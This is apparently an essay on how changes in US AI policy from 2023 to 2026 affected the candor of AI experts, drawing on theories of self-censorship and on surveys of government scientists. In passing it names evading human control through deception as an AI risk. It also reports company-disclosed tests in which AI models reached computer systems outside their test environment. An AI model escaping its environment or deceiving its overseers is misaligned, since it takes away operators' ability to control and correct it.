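# Political change and the candor of AI experts in public policy debate

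## Who the experts are and how AI policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Governments rely on specialists to tell them what advanced AI systems can do and what harm might follow. Few legislators can evaluate an AI model themselves, and the people who can mostly work in universities, companies and public laboratories. Candor here means saying what one believes about a question in one's field, in public or to officials, without softening it for fear of consequences. Candor becomes harder when a new government takes office or a sitting one changes its mind, because a warning that officials welcomed one year may annoy them the next.

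Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where most of the frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models) are based and where federal policy on AI risk reversed twice between 2023 and 2026. "AI risk" covers deliberate misuse, such as a novice using a model to break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot easily stop it.

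### The speakers

Most expert testimony on these risks comes from four groups, and each has its own paymaster and its own reasons to be careful.

| Group | Who pays them | Who can penalise them |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | Universities; government agencies, foundations and companies through grants | Funders, who can end a grant; universities, which control jobs and promotion |
| AI company staff | The company, in salary and shares | The company, through dismissal or a lawsuit; indirectly, a government that punishes the company |
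| Government scientists | The taxpayer, through an agency | Agency heads and the political appointees above them |
| Former officials | Think tanks, universities, law firms, companies | New employers and clients; a government that can refuse them access or future posts |

Tenure, a permanent university post, protects a professor's job but little else. A laboratory also needs money for students and computing time, and in the United States much of that money comes from federal agencies whose priorities change with the presidential administration. Doctoral students and researchers on visas have no tenure.

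Company staff know things that outsiders cannot, such as how a model behaved in tests before release. They also have the most money at stake, since much of their pay is in shares. A government has little direct power over them, but it can withdraw contracts or goodwill from their employer, which gives managers a reason to care what employees say. The leading example is the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

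The most important government scientists for this topic work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. New federal employees serve a probationary period in which managers can dismiss them easily, and a young agency has mostly new employees. In February 2025, as the administration began firing probationary staff across the government, Axios reported that the institute was among the targets and that most of its staff were probationary. Axios could not establish whether officials had targeted them because of the subject they worked on or because they were the easiest to fire. Colleagues deciding how to word the next report may find that uncertainty as discouraging as a clear answer.

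In the same Axios article, Jim Secreto, former deputy chief of staff to the Biden administration's commerce secretary, spoke under his own name and called cuts to AI safety staff a mistake. A former senior Commerce Department employee who spoke anonymously was much blunter, describing the administration as "allergic" to the word safety and predicting danger from its reduced view into the most powerful models. Two people are very little evidence of a link between anonymity and candor, and Axios gave no reason for the anonymity.

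People also move between the groups. A professor may consult for a company, and an official may leave government for a think tank or a laboratory. Such moves help researchers study candor because the person's knowledge stays much the same while who can punish them changes.

### Candor and three ways to lose it

Suppose a government scientist tests a new AI model and concludes that it could help a small group of attackers shut down a regional power grid. The scientist shows candor by telling a congressional committee exactly that, with as much confidence as the tests justify.

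Self-censorship means withholding or softening one's view because of expected consequences, without being ordered to. For example, a scientist who worries that blunt wording could cost the unit its budget might write that the results "merit further study", even though nobody asked for gentler wording.

Censorship requires an authority whose order or rule stops a statement or publication, as when the head of an agency tells a scientist to delete a finding.

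A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they saw others punished or threatened, even though they were not punished themselves. For example, an agency fires a scientist who studied an AI model, and a university researcher whom nobody has contacted reads the news and shelves a paper on a similar model.

The main difficulty in measuring self-censorship is that a mild sentence from someone who is holding back looks just like one from someone with a mild opinion. Censorship is easier to detect because it tends to leave traces, such as a memo or a deleted page.

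Experts can also be candid whether or not they are right or worried about AI. An expert who thought fears of AI were exaggerated in 2023, but kept quiet because officials and funders seemed to disagree, was self-censoring just as much as an alarmed expert who went quiet in 2025. A researcher who now says "security" instead of "safety" has lost no candor if listeners come away with the same idea of the danger, but has lost some if the new word leaves out part of it. Federal policy since 2023 has used several terms that might do so.

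### What Washington wanted to hear

The changes are easier to follow through one example, the warning that a powerful AI model could help attackers break into computer systems or could escape its operators' control, and that people outside the company should therefore help test it before release.

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to security testing carried out partly by independent experts, but that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing. By the end of the year 15 companies had signed, and the White House (2024) announced the following July that Apple had too.

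President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril", and the first of its eight guiding principles is safety and security, including testing AI systems before use. The order has a legal category for the most worrying systems, the "dual-use foundation model", and gives three examples of abilities that could place a model in it: substantially helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful offensive hacking, and evading human control through deception. An expert who warned of these dangers in late 2023 was therefore repeating the president, who had also told agencies to take academics' views into account.

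The order's other principles covered workers, privacy, consumer protection, and equity and civil rights, so someone who disliked the civil-rights provisions could reject the whole document without taking a position on hacking or loss of control.

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th among 78 revoked measures. The rescission order's statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, immigration and climate regulation, but does not mention AI. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. He directed advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's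 order, including the testing work of government scientists, and directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim.

Vice President JD Vance set out the new attitude on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. World leaders had begun the summit series to talk about AI safety, as Shivaram (2025) recalled on NPR, but Vance opened by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" instead. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), includes the line that people remembered: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

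A less famous passage bears more directly on company staff. Vance said that the firms demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those that already dominated the market. When such a firm asks for safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the firm. The suspicion has some basis, since costly rules can keep small competitors out. But it also means that employees of large AI companies, including those who know the most about the strongest models, can expect listeners to take their warnings for a sales tactic.

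Vance's speech contained no censorship by the definitions above. He forbade nobody to speak, and he promised that American AI would never restrict free speech. But he did make clear to experts in the field which subject the administration found tiresome. The United States also did not sign a joint statement that more than 60 nations signed at the summit, according to the Associated Press (2025), and Axios reported that AI Safety Institute staff had not been invited to Paris. Axios then asked the offices of four senators to comment on the cuts at the institute. The senators, two from each party, had led a joint effort on AI policy in the previous Congress, and all four offices declined to comment.

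The Trump administration held that position for more than a year. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what his administration considered a costly patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026, at the next summit, in India, his science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

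Meanwhile, A&O Shearman's legal briefing *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration over how to weigh the fear of AI-accelerated cyberattacks against the wish to leave the industry alone. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, linked the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other industry figures.

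Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". He told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

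Federal policy again addressed the danger from hacking and included testing before release, but Trump's order omits biological weapons and loss of control, both of which were in Biden's definition. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet the White House issued with the order, still describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

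The government also wanted to hear the warning in private. The benchmarks are classified, and companies share their models under nondisclosure terms. On 9 September a group of advocates complained that even the framework for these reviews was confidential and urged Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An expert inside such a process might be entirely candid with officials without the public hearing any of it.

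More of the warning came back on 29 September 2026, when Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lays out:

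- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

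The outside evaluator resembles the independent experts of 2023, and the attention to alignment revives some of the concern about control that disappeared from federal policy in January 2025. That concern had become hard to avoid because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models reached computer systems outside the test environment.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." If Basu is right, companies could now admit danger to their auditors while sounding cheerful in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Basu calls a bogeyman of Trump's movement, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks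 presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Within two days of the vote, Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, was asking the incoming majority for these standards. Trump remains president, so from January an expert may face a committee chair who wants to hear all of their warnings about AI and an agency head who wants to hear only about hacking.

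### Belief or speech

In just under three years, the same warning went from welcome to unwelcome to partly welcome again. An election explains the first change, but the second came by June 2026, under the same president and vice president who had dismissed the subject in early 2025. Political volatility, meaning frequent or sharp changes in which views a government rewards or punishes, therefore does not follow the electoral calendar. An expert cannot just wait for the next election to learn what will be safe to say.

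If experts spoke differently in 2025 than in 2023, they may have changed their beliefs or only what they said. AI changed enormously over these years, and a researcher might honestly have grown less worried in 2024, when models had not done harm, and more worried in 2026, when models began breaking into computers. The administration's second change of direction may have had the same cause. Or perhaps no individual changed, and different people were speaking because alarmed scientists had lost their posts or invitations while calmer colleagues kept theirs.

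All three can look the same in a transcript. Telling them apart requires evidence that holds something fixed: anonymous answers alongside public ones, the same person's statements before and after leaving a job, or one person's statements on the same question under two governments.

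## How an expert decides whether to speak

An expert with something unwelcome to report can state it frankly, state it vaguely or keep quiet. In the simplest account, the expert multiplies the size of a possible penalty by its probability for each option, subtracts the result from the value of speaking, and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose a professor who depends on a federal grant finds that a new AI model could help a small group shut down a power grid. The professor wants to influence policy, so telling a congressional committee frankly is worth 30 (all numbers here are invented). A vague statement that the model "raises questions" is worth 10, because it alerts a few careful listeners and annoys nobody. Silence is worth 0, and losing the grant is worth −100. The present government is friendly, so frank testimony has only a 5% chance of losing the professor the grant.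 The expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which leaves frank testimony worth 25, well above the vague statement's 10.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a hostile government follows and, if so, a 60% chance that it would punish the old testimony. That adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 = 30 to the expected penalty, bringing it to 35.

| Choice | Value | Net value, friendly government only | Net value, possible hostile successor |
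|---|---|---|---|
| Frank statement | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| Vague statement | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vague statement is now the professor's better choice, although the government in office would still welcome the frank one. With these numbers, the professor turns vague once the probability of a hostile successor passes 25%, while frankness remains better than silence until about 42%. A moderate political risk therefore makes experts vague before it makes them silent, and anyone who only counts how many experts testify will miss the change.

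Experts have to consider the future political climate because their statements stay on record. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), attributes Philip Jessup's failure to win Senate approval for a diplomatic post in the 1950s to a conference on China policy that Jessup had attended years earlier. A professor who testifies before Congress cannot remove the transcript the way some people remove old social media posts. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, cite research showing that Twitter users in Hong Kong deleted old posts after a new national security law came in.

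The size of the penalty varies from person to person, and for company staff it may include losing shares. But the example does not explain why anyone would want to punish an accurate warning.

### What listeners infer

In Loury's explanation, listeners use a statement as evidence about the speaker. Suppose that the people most devoted to a group's values also most want to stay in good standing, and that the group shuts out anyone who says certain things. Then those still willing to say them will mostly be less devoted. A listener who knows nothing else about someone who says them can reasonably guess that the speaker is disloyal, which gives loyal members another reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

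Loury's clearest case is the campaign in the 1980s for American universities to sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help. These presidents minded most about looking like apologists for apartheid, so they gave in early. The presidents who still resisted openly were increasingly those who cared less about the cause, and resistance became a fairly accurate sign of not caring. Loury complains that universities decided without properly debating whether selling would work.

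The same process could occur in Washington. In 2025, an adviser who shared the Trump administration's aims but thought advanced models were dangerous had more to lose by saying so than a Democrat whom the administration already distrusted. If such advisers kept quiet, officials would have heard the warning mostly from opponents and concluded it was partisan.

Loury also explains why a disclaimer rarely helps. A speaker who begins by insisting on their loyalty shows that they know the next sentence will sound disloyal. Vagueness works better because each listener can supply a different meaning, and Loury thinks much political euphemism is deliberately vague for this reason. Some speakers have what he calls "natural cover". Richard Nixon, for example, could change American policy towards China because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism.

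The theory rests on cases that Loury chose, and he admits one of them does not quite fit. Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech that described too vividly why Germans had admired Hitler. Everyone knew Jenninger was not a Nazi. Loury suggests that some listeners wanted to punish him anyway, so that real neo-Nazis would not feel free to talk the same way. Listeners can punish a speaker to deter others, as well as for what they have concluded about him.

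In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris built a formal model on Loury's idea and found that honest advisers may shade their advice even when nobody threatens them. In the model, an official has to choose how strong a policy should be, and the right choice depends on a fact the official cannot observe, such as whether a new AI model is dangerous. (Morris's own examples include affirmative action and Cold War policy on Cuba.) An adviser has a test result that is usually right. The adviser is either honest and wants what the official wants, or biased and always wants a stronger policy, and the official cannot tell which. After the decision, the official learns the truth, revises their opinion of the adviser, and meets the adviser again over a new question.

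Morris solves the model backwards, starting with the last meeting. Nobody needs a reputation after that, so an honest adviser reports the test truthfully and a biased one always reports danger. Suppose the test is right 90% of the time and danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. If the official thinks there is an 80% chance that the adviser is honest, a report of danger makes the official 77% sure that there is danger. If the official thinks that chance is only 50%, the same report makes the official 63% sure. An honest adviser who wants to be useful in the last meeting therefore needs the official's trust by then.

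In the first meeting, reporting danger always lowers the official's trust, even when the danger turns out to be real, because biased advisers report danger more often than honest ones. If the honest adviser again reports truthfully and the biased one always reports danger, a correct warning lowers trust from 80% to 78%, and a false alarm lowers it to 29%. A reassuring report raises it to 100%, even if it was wrong, because a biased adviser would never have given it. An honest adviser who cares enough about later questions will therefore play down a danger that the test has found.

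Morris proves that if the later questions matter enough, the official learns nothing from the first report. Once honest advisers start playing down danger, a warning becomes stronger evidence of bias, so biased advisers stop giving warnings too.

Vice President Vance put company staff in this position when he advised his audience in Paris to ask whether dominant firms want safety rules for their own benefit. But officials can also fear the opposite bias. An official who suspects companies of hiding dangers will trust an employee less for a reassuring report, which gives an honest employee a reason to exaggerate the danger. Morris's model therefore implies that a change of government can reverse the slant of advice as well as reduce the amount of it.

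Morris argues, however, that replacing one word with another, such as "safety" with "security", does little harm if listeners can translate it back. Morris also argues that an official's attention to advisers' reputations restrains biased advisers and helps expose them, and that this benefit outweighs the harm in some cases.

Chen and Ishida (2015) extended the model in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* and found that, in some circumstances, unbiased experts deliberately take the unwelcome position to protect their reputations. This can happen when listeners have learned to distrust agreeable advice, because a blunt statement then shows that the expert is not seeking approval.

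### Watching everyone else

Loury and Morris concentrate on what an audience thinks of a speaker, while the German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann was interested in how speakers see the audience. In her theory of the spiral of silence, published in the 1970s, people fear isolation and so keep track of which opinions are gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered hold back while those who feel they are in the majority speak up, so the minority looks smaller than it is and more of its members go quiet. According to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*, the process depends on high public uncertainty about a topic and a growing flow of communication about it, which is a fair description of AI since 2023.

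The evidence for the spiral of silence is weaker than its fame suggests. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies and found only a small link between how people perceive the climate of opinion and whether they express their views. Whose opinion people are watching also seems to matter. *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019) reported an online experiment in which agreement with other commenters on a forum affected whether people spoke out, while agreement with opinion polls did not. The subjects were not experts discussing their own field. Still, colleagues are the closest thing an AI researcher has to those commenters, so a new government may affect researchers mainly by changing the climate of opinion in their laboratories.

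The economist Timur Kuran studied people who, instead of staying silent, profess a view they do not hold. He calls this preference falsification and defines it as choosing a public preference that differs from one's private one (Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the full definition). An expert who calls a risk small while believing it is large does something similar, and leaves the public worse informed than if they had said nothing.

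Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise people. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, Kuran (1989) points out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about how easily those governments could collapse.

In a hypothetical group of ten AI researchers, all believe that a model is dangerous. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, the first speaks and nobody follows. An observer would see a consensus in one case and a lone crank in the other, although all ten hold the same belief in both and only one person's willingness to speak has changed. In *Self-Censorship,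 Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury describes public discourse as subject to this sort of coordination failure.

If Kuran is right, expert opinion on AI could appear to change suddenly when a government changes or a few respected people speak first. But his theory is much better at explaining such a shift afterwards than at forecasting it, because a forecast would require knowing the opinions that people are hiding.

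### Caution without a threat

Some scientists may understate alarming findings under any government. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), call this "erring on the side of least drama". They compared past climate forecasts with what happened and found that the forecasts were more often too mild than too alarming. In 2001, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. There are exceptions, such as the panel's first report, which overestimated warming.

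Fear of attack partly explains why experts hold back. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and a *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of raising a false alarm for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told the researchers that industry's attacks on the climate scientist Ben Santer after the 1995 report had made others more careful. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, believed that scientists' own best guesses had often been more pessimistic than those in the published report.

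Brysse and colleagues give more weight to scientists' own habits. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and their statistical conventions set a stricter limit on false alarms than on missed dangers. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, though no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. Political pressure usually pushes scientists further toward the caution they already favor.

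Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2019) objected that the examples show a preference for quantities over qualitative reasoning. The objection is serious, because a scientist who leaves out whatever cannot be calculated will produce a mild forecast without being timid. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that they reviewed a small share of all forecasts. But if AI researchers have the same habits, they would understate risks under both friendly and hostile governments, and comparing their statements before and after an election would not reveal this understatement.

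### Why some people speak anyway

The value of 30 in the professor's calculation stands for several rewards, including influence and the satisfaction of being honest. Kuran includes this satisfaction in his theory. The newsletter post *Quick Take* reproduces a passage in which he argues that people gain something from "displaying personal integrity" and therefore lose something when they hide their views. Frankness can also bring attention and a reputation for courage. A record that a hostile government would punish may help the speaker under the next friendly one. And an expert who believes that silence could cost lives may feel a duty to speak that no plausible penalty outweighs. Loury ended his 1994 essay with the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who urged people to "live within the truth". In *Self-Censorship*, the book that grew out of the essay, Loury still calls on as many people as possible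 to take the risk.

A hostile government can increase these rewards. With such a government already in office and a 0.6 chance of punishment, the professor's expected penalty is 60, so frankness must be worth more than 70 to beat a vague statement worth 10. It may well be, because journalists want the story, opposition politicians offer a platform, and the warning matters more when fewer people are giving it. A government can also punish someone so severely that it has little left to threaten. If the professor has already lost the grant and could lose only 20 more, the expected penalty falls to 12, and frankness is the better choice even at its original value of 30. Some people also dislike being pushed, and Brysse and colleagues note that outside pressure on scientists can backfire for that reason.

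Daymude and colleagues show that the type of punishment affects who becomes defiant. In their model, each person has a level of dissent they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a boldness, which is how much they value expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. An authority punishes the dissent it notices above a tolerated level, and it is more likely to notice stronger dissent.

Suppose that the authority tolerates dissent up to a strength of 0.2, that its chance of noticing a statement rises steadily from 50% for the mildest to 100% for the strongest, and that every punishment has a severity of 1. Two experts both have a boldness of 2. The first would like to speak at strength 0.5. Toning this down to 0.2 would mean a loss of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than the expected punishment of 0.75 for speaking freely, so this expert tones it down. The second would like to speak at 0.7.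 Toning this down to 0.2 would mean a loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is more than the expected punishment of 0.85, so this expert speaks freely.

An all-or-nothing penalty, such as cancelling a grant, tends to silence experts who are moderately worried, while the most alarmed keep talking. Loury expects the same result for a different reason, since moderates do not want listeners to mistake them for zealots. When the penalty grows with the strength of the criticism, experts with mild criticisms voice them in full and those with the strongest views tone them down.

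Speaking out is also safer when many others do it. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that adjusts its policy step by step over a population of 100,000. Punishing everyone takes a lot of resources, so the authority becomes severe only after most people have begun to censor themselves. If the population is bold enough at the start, the authority usually ends up tolerating dissent. The simulation leaves out sudden outside shocks such as elections, so it applies better to gradual tightening under one government than to the abrupt changes in American AI policy.

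### Fear and legitimate restraint

Experts sometimes leave things out for reasons other than self-censorship. They may be unsure of a result, have no special knowledge of the question, or know technical details that are dangerous to share. A scientist who finds that a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen should report the finding but keep the instructions private. This is still candid as long as listeners understand how serious the problem is. Chamlee-Wright argues in *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy* that holding back can improve discussion as well as damage it, and uses Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer, to help tell which. A practical version of this test is to ask whether the expert would still hold back if nobody could punish them.

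The answer is not always clear, even to the expert. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their computer models could explain. The report's authors could have presented their sea-level estimate as a probable minimum. Instead they assumed that the ice would keep flowing at a roughly constant rate and projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. Soon afterwards individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres. Several of the authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible at the time, while critics thought the estimate gave too mild an impression. The authors attached a caveat about the ice, which counts in their favour because someone hiding a worrying number out of fear would have little reason to point out where it was missing.

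## What surveys of scientists and AI researchers show

If experts weigh the likely penalty before they speak, more of them should hold back under a hostile government than under a friendly one. The clearest test is to ask similar people the same question under both kinds of government. Pollsters have rarely done this, and the best examples are surveys of scientists who study fish, medicines and the climate.

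### Canada under Harper and Trudeau

In June 2013 Canada's largest union of government scientists, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), hired the polling firm Environics to survey its members. Stephen Harper's Conservatives had governed since 2006, and journalists had reported several cases of officials stopping scientists from discussing their published research. Environics invited 15,398 scientists, and 4,069 (26%) took part, according to PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013).

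Ninety percent said they could not speak "freely and without constraints" to the media about their work. Since 2007 Environment Canada had required its scientists to go through communications staff for every interview, so even a scientist who got permission after a few days could not claim to speak without constraints. Two other answers are more informative. In the previous five years, managers or public relations staff had prevented 37% from answering a question they had the expertise to answer. And 86% believed that if a departmental decision threatened public health, safety or the environment, they could not share their concerns publicly without fear of censure or retaliation.

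The 37% figure measures censorship. The 86% figure is the share of scientists who expected a penalty, and it doesn't show how many had kept quiet. The union also had no figures from before Harper. One respondent with 20 years in government wrote that they had never seen such a media policy, but that is one person's memory.

Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the 2015 election and rolled back the restrictions. The union repeated its survey in 2017, 2021 and 2024, and PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada's future* compares the results. The most detailed figures cover scientists who reported being asked to change or leave out findings for non-scientific reasons.

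| Who made the request | 2013 (Harper) | 2017 (Trudeau) | 2024 (Trudeau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and supervisors | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| Business and industry | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Political staff | 15% | 5% | 8% |

The change of government seems to have reduced requests from political staff, which fell by two-thirds, more than requests from anyone else. Requests from managers also fell, but managers remained the most common source. The percentage of scientists reporting political requests later rose under the same prime minister, mainly because the later figure is based on fewer respondents. The number reporting them rose only from 144 in 2017 to 152 in 2024.

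PIPSC uses the results in bargaining with the government, so it is not a neutral pollster. It reports, however, that many government scientists do not use their new right to speak because they do not know they have it, which a theory based on fear would miss. A friendlier government can change the rules in a year, but some of the scientists the old rules silenced may never hear about the change.

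### Researchers whom Congress singled out

Researchers can also compare scientists before and after a political attack. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, four of which paid for studies of sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a committee staffer who meant to send NIH a list of ten questionable grants sent the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore it. NIH reviewed every grant anyway and defended them all, and nobody lost funding.

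The sociologist Joanna Kempner studied how the episode had affected the researchers. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) reports interviews with 30 of them and a survey of all 162 people whom the politicians or the list had named, of whom 82 (51%) replied.

Of the respondents, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One described sex workers as "women at risk". Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four of the 82 had changed careers, and one of them had left the country.

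Like the professor in the earlier example, the researchers Kempner surveyed became vague about their work, although they were never penalized, and many did not expect to be. While 55% thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner thinks they felt safe because they had disguised their work.

NIH staff could translate the new words back, so by Morris's argument such changes are fairly harmless. According to the researchers, some of the staff had recommended the new words. But people outside NIH who searched the public grants database for "sex workers" would no longer find the study, and some researchers said the new wording hid the most innovative work. A few told Kempner that the advice went beyond vocabulary and amounted to doing a different project.

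About 10% also felt pride on learning that they were on the list, and 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of them called being listed a badge of honour and said that it strengthened their resolve to finish the research, but they censored themselves too. A reporter who interviewed only defiant experts would therefore get the wrong idea of how careful they can be in their funding applications.

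Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher blamed it on the controversy, which guards against counting ordinary changes of interest. But the researchers were recalling events from two or three years before, and Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. The people who took part may also have been unusual. Three declined because they feared that someone would subpoena their answers, while eight were openly enthusiastic, so the true rate of self-censorship could be higher or lower.

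### Federal scientists under Trump and Biden

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists since 2004. Goldman, Carter and colleagues (2020) report in *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* that the 2018 survey, in Trump's second year, went to more than 63,000 people at 16 agencies. The group reported nearly 5,000 responses in its press release, *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era* (2018), or about one for every thirteen people surveyed.

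More than 700 of these scientists, about one respondent in seven, said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being explicitly ordered to. Jacob Carter, a scientist at the group, gives the count in Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves*.

The group ran the survey again in September and October 2022, under Biden. It invited 46,616 scientists at six agencies, and 1,828 replied (3.9%). *Getting Science Back on Track* (Desikan and Carter, 2023) describes a much happier workforce. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 51% said their office had become more effective over the previous two years, compared with 5% in 2018. Scientists at most agencies also reported less political interference in decisions.

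Respondents reported censorship at similar rates in 2018 and 2022. In 2022, 26% said that someone had asked them to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work, and 16% said they had been told to avoid a contentious topic. In answer to another 2022 question, 23% said they had chosen to avoid contentious topics or terms without being told to.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that scientists speak freely under friendly governments. It was also an unwelcome result for the group that reported it, which praised Biden's record on science. The Canadian figures suggest that managers may keep making such requests whoever is in power. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the Trump years, which several mentioned in their written comments. Respondents may also have worried about a later administration. A scientist at the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote of a "constant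 fear that it can all be demolished again" under one. The professor in the earlier example softened testimony for the same reason.

Word counts do not rely on memory. Carter cites an analysis by National Public Radio (NPR), which found that the phrase "climate change" appeared 40% less often in 2017 than in 2016 in the titles and summaries of grants from the National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of research. Scientists may have dropped the phrase, as Kempner's researchers had described doing. But NPR counted the grants that the foundation awarded, not the applications it received, so scientists may instead have applied for less climate research, or the foundation may have chosen different projects. Only dropping the phrase is clearly a change in how scientists talk, and none of these explanations means that scientists' beliefs had changed.

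Some of the caution began before the new government took office. In December 2016, a month before Trump's inauguration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cancelled a conference on climate change and health after months of planning. The agency mentioned budget priorities. Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association and the planned keynote speaker, suspected that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming president and called the cancellation a "strategic retreat". If Benjamin was right, a survey with a December 2016 baseline would have started too late to record conditions before the caution began.

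### American researchers since January 2025

Trump's second administration has fired government researchers, cancelled grants and frozen the funding of leading universities. *Trump's 'fear factor'* (Science, 2025) describes how Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist, launched a programme in February 2025 to help scientists and journalists facing harassment. She announced it quietly because publicity might have endangered its funding. Several groups have since tried to measure how common such caution is.

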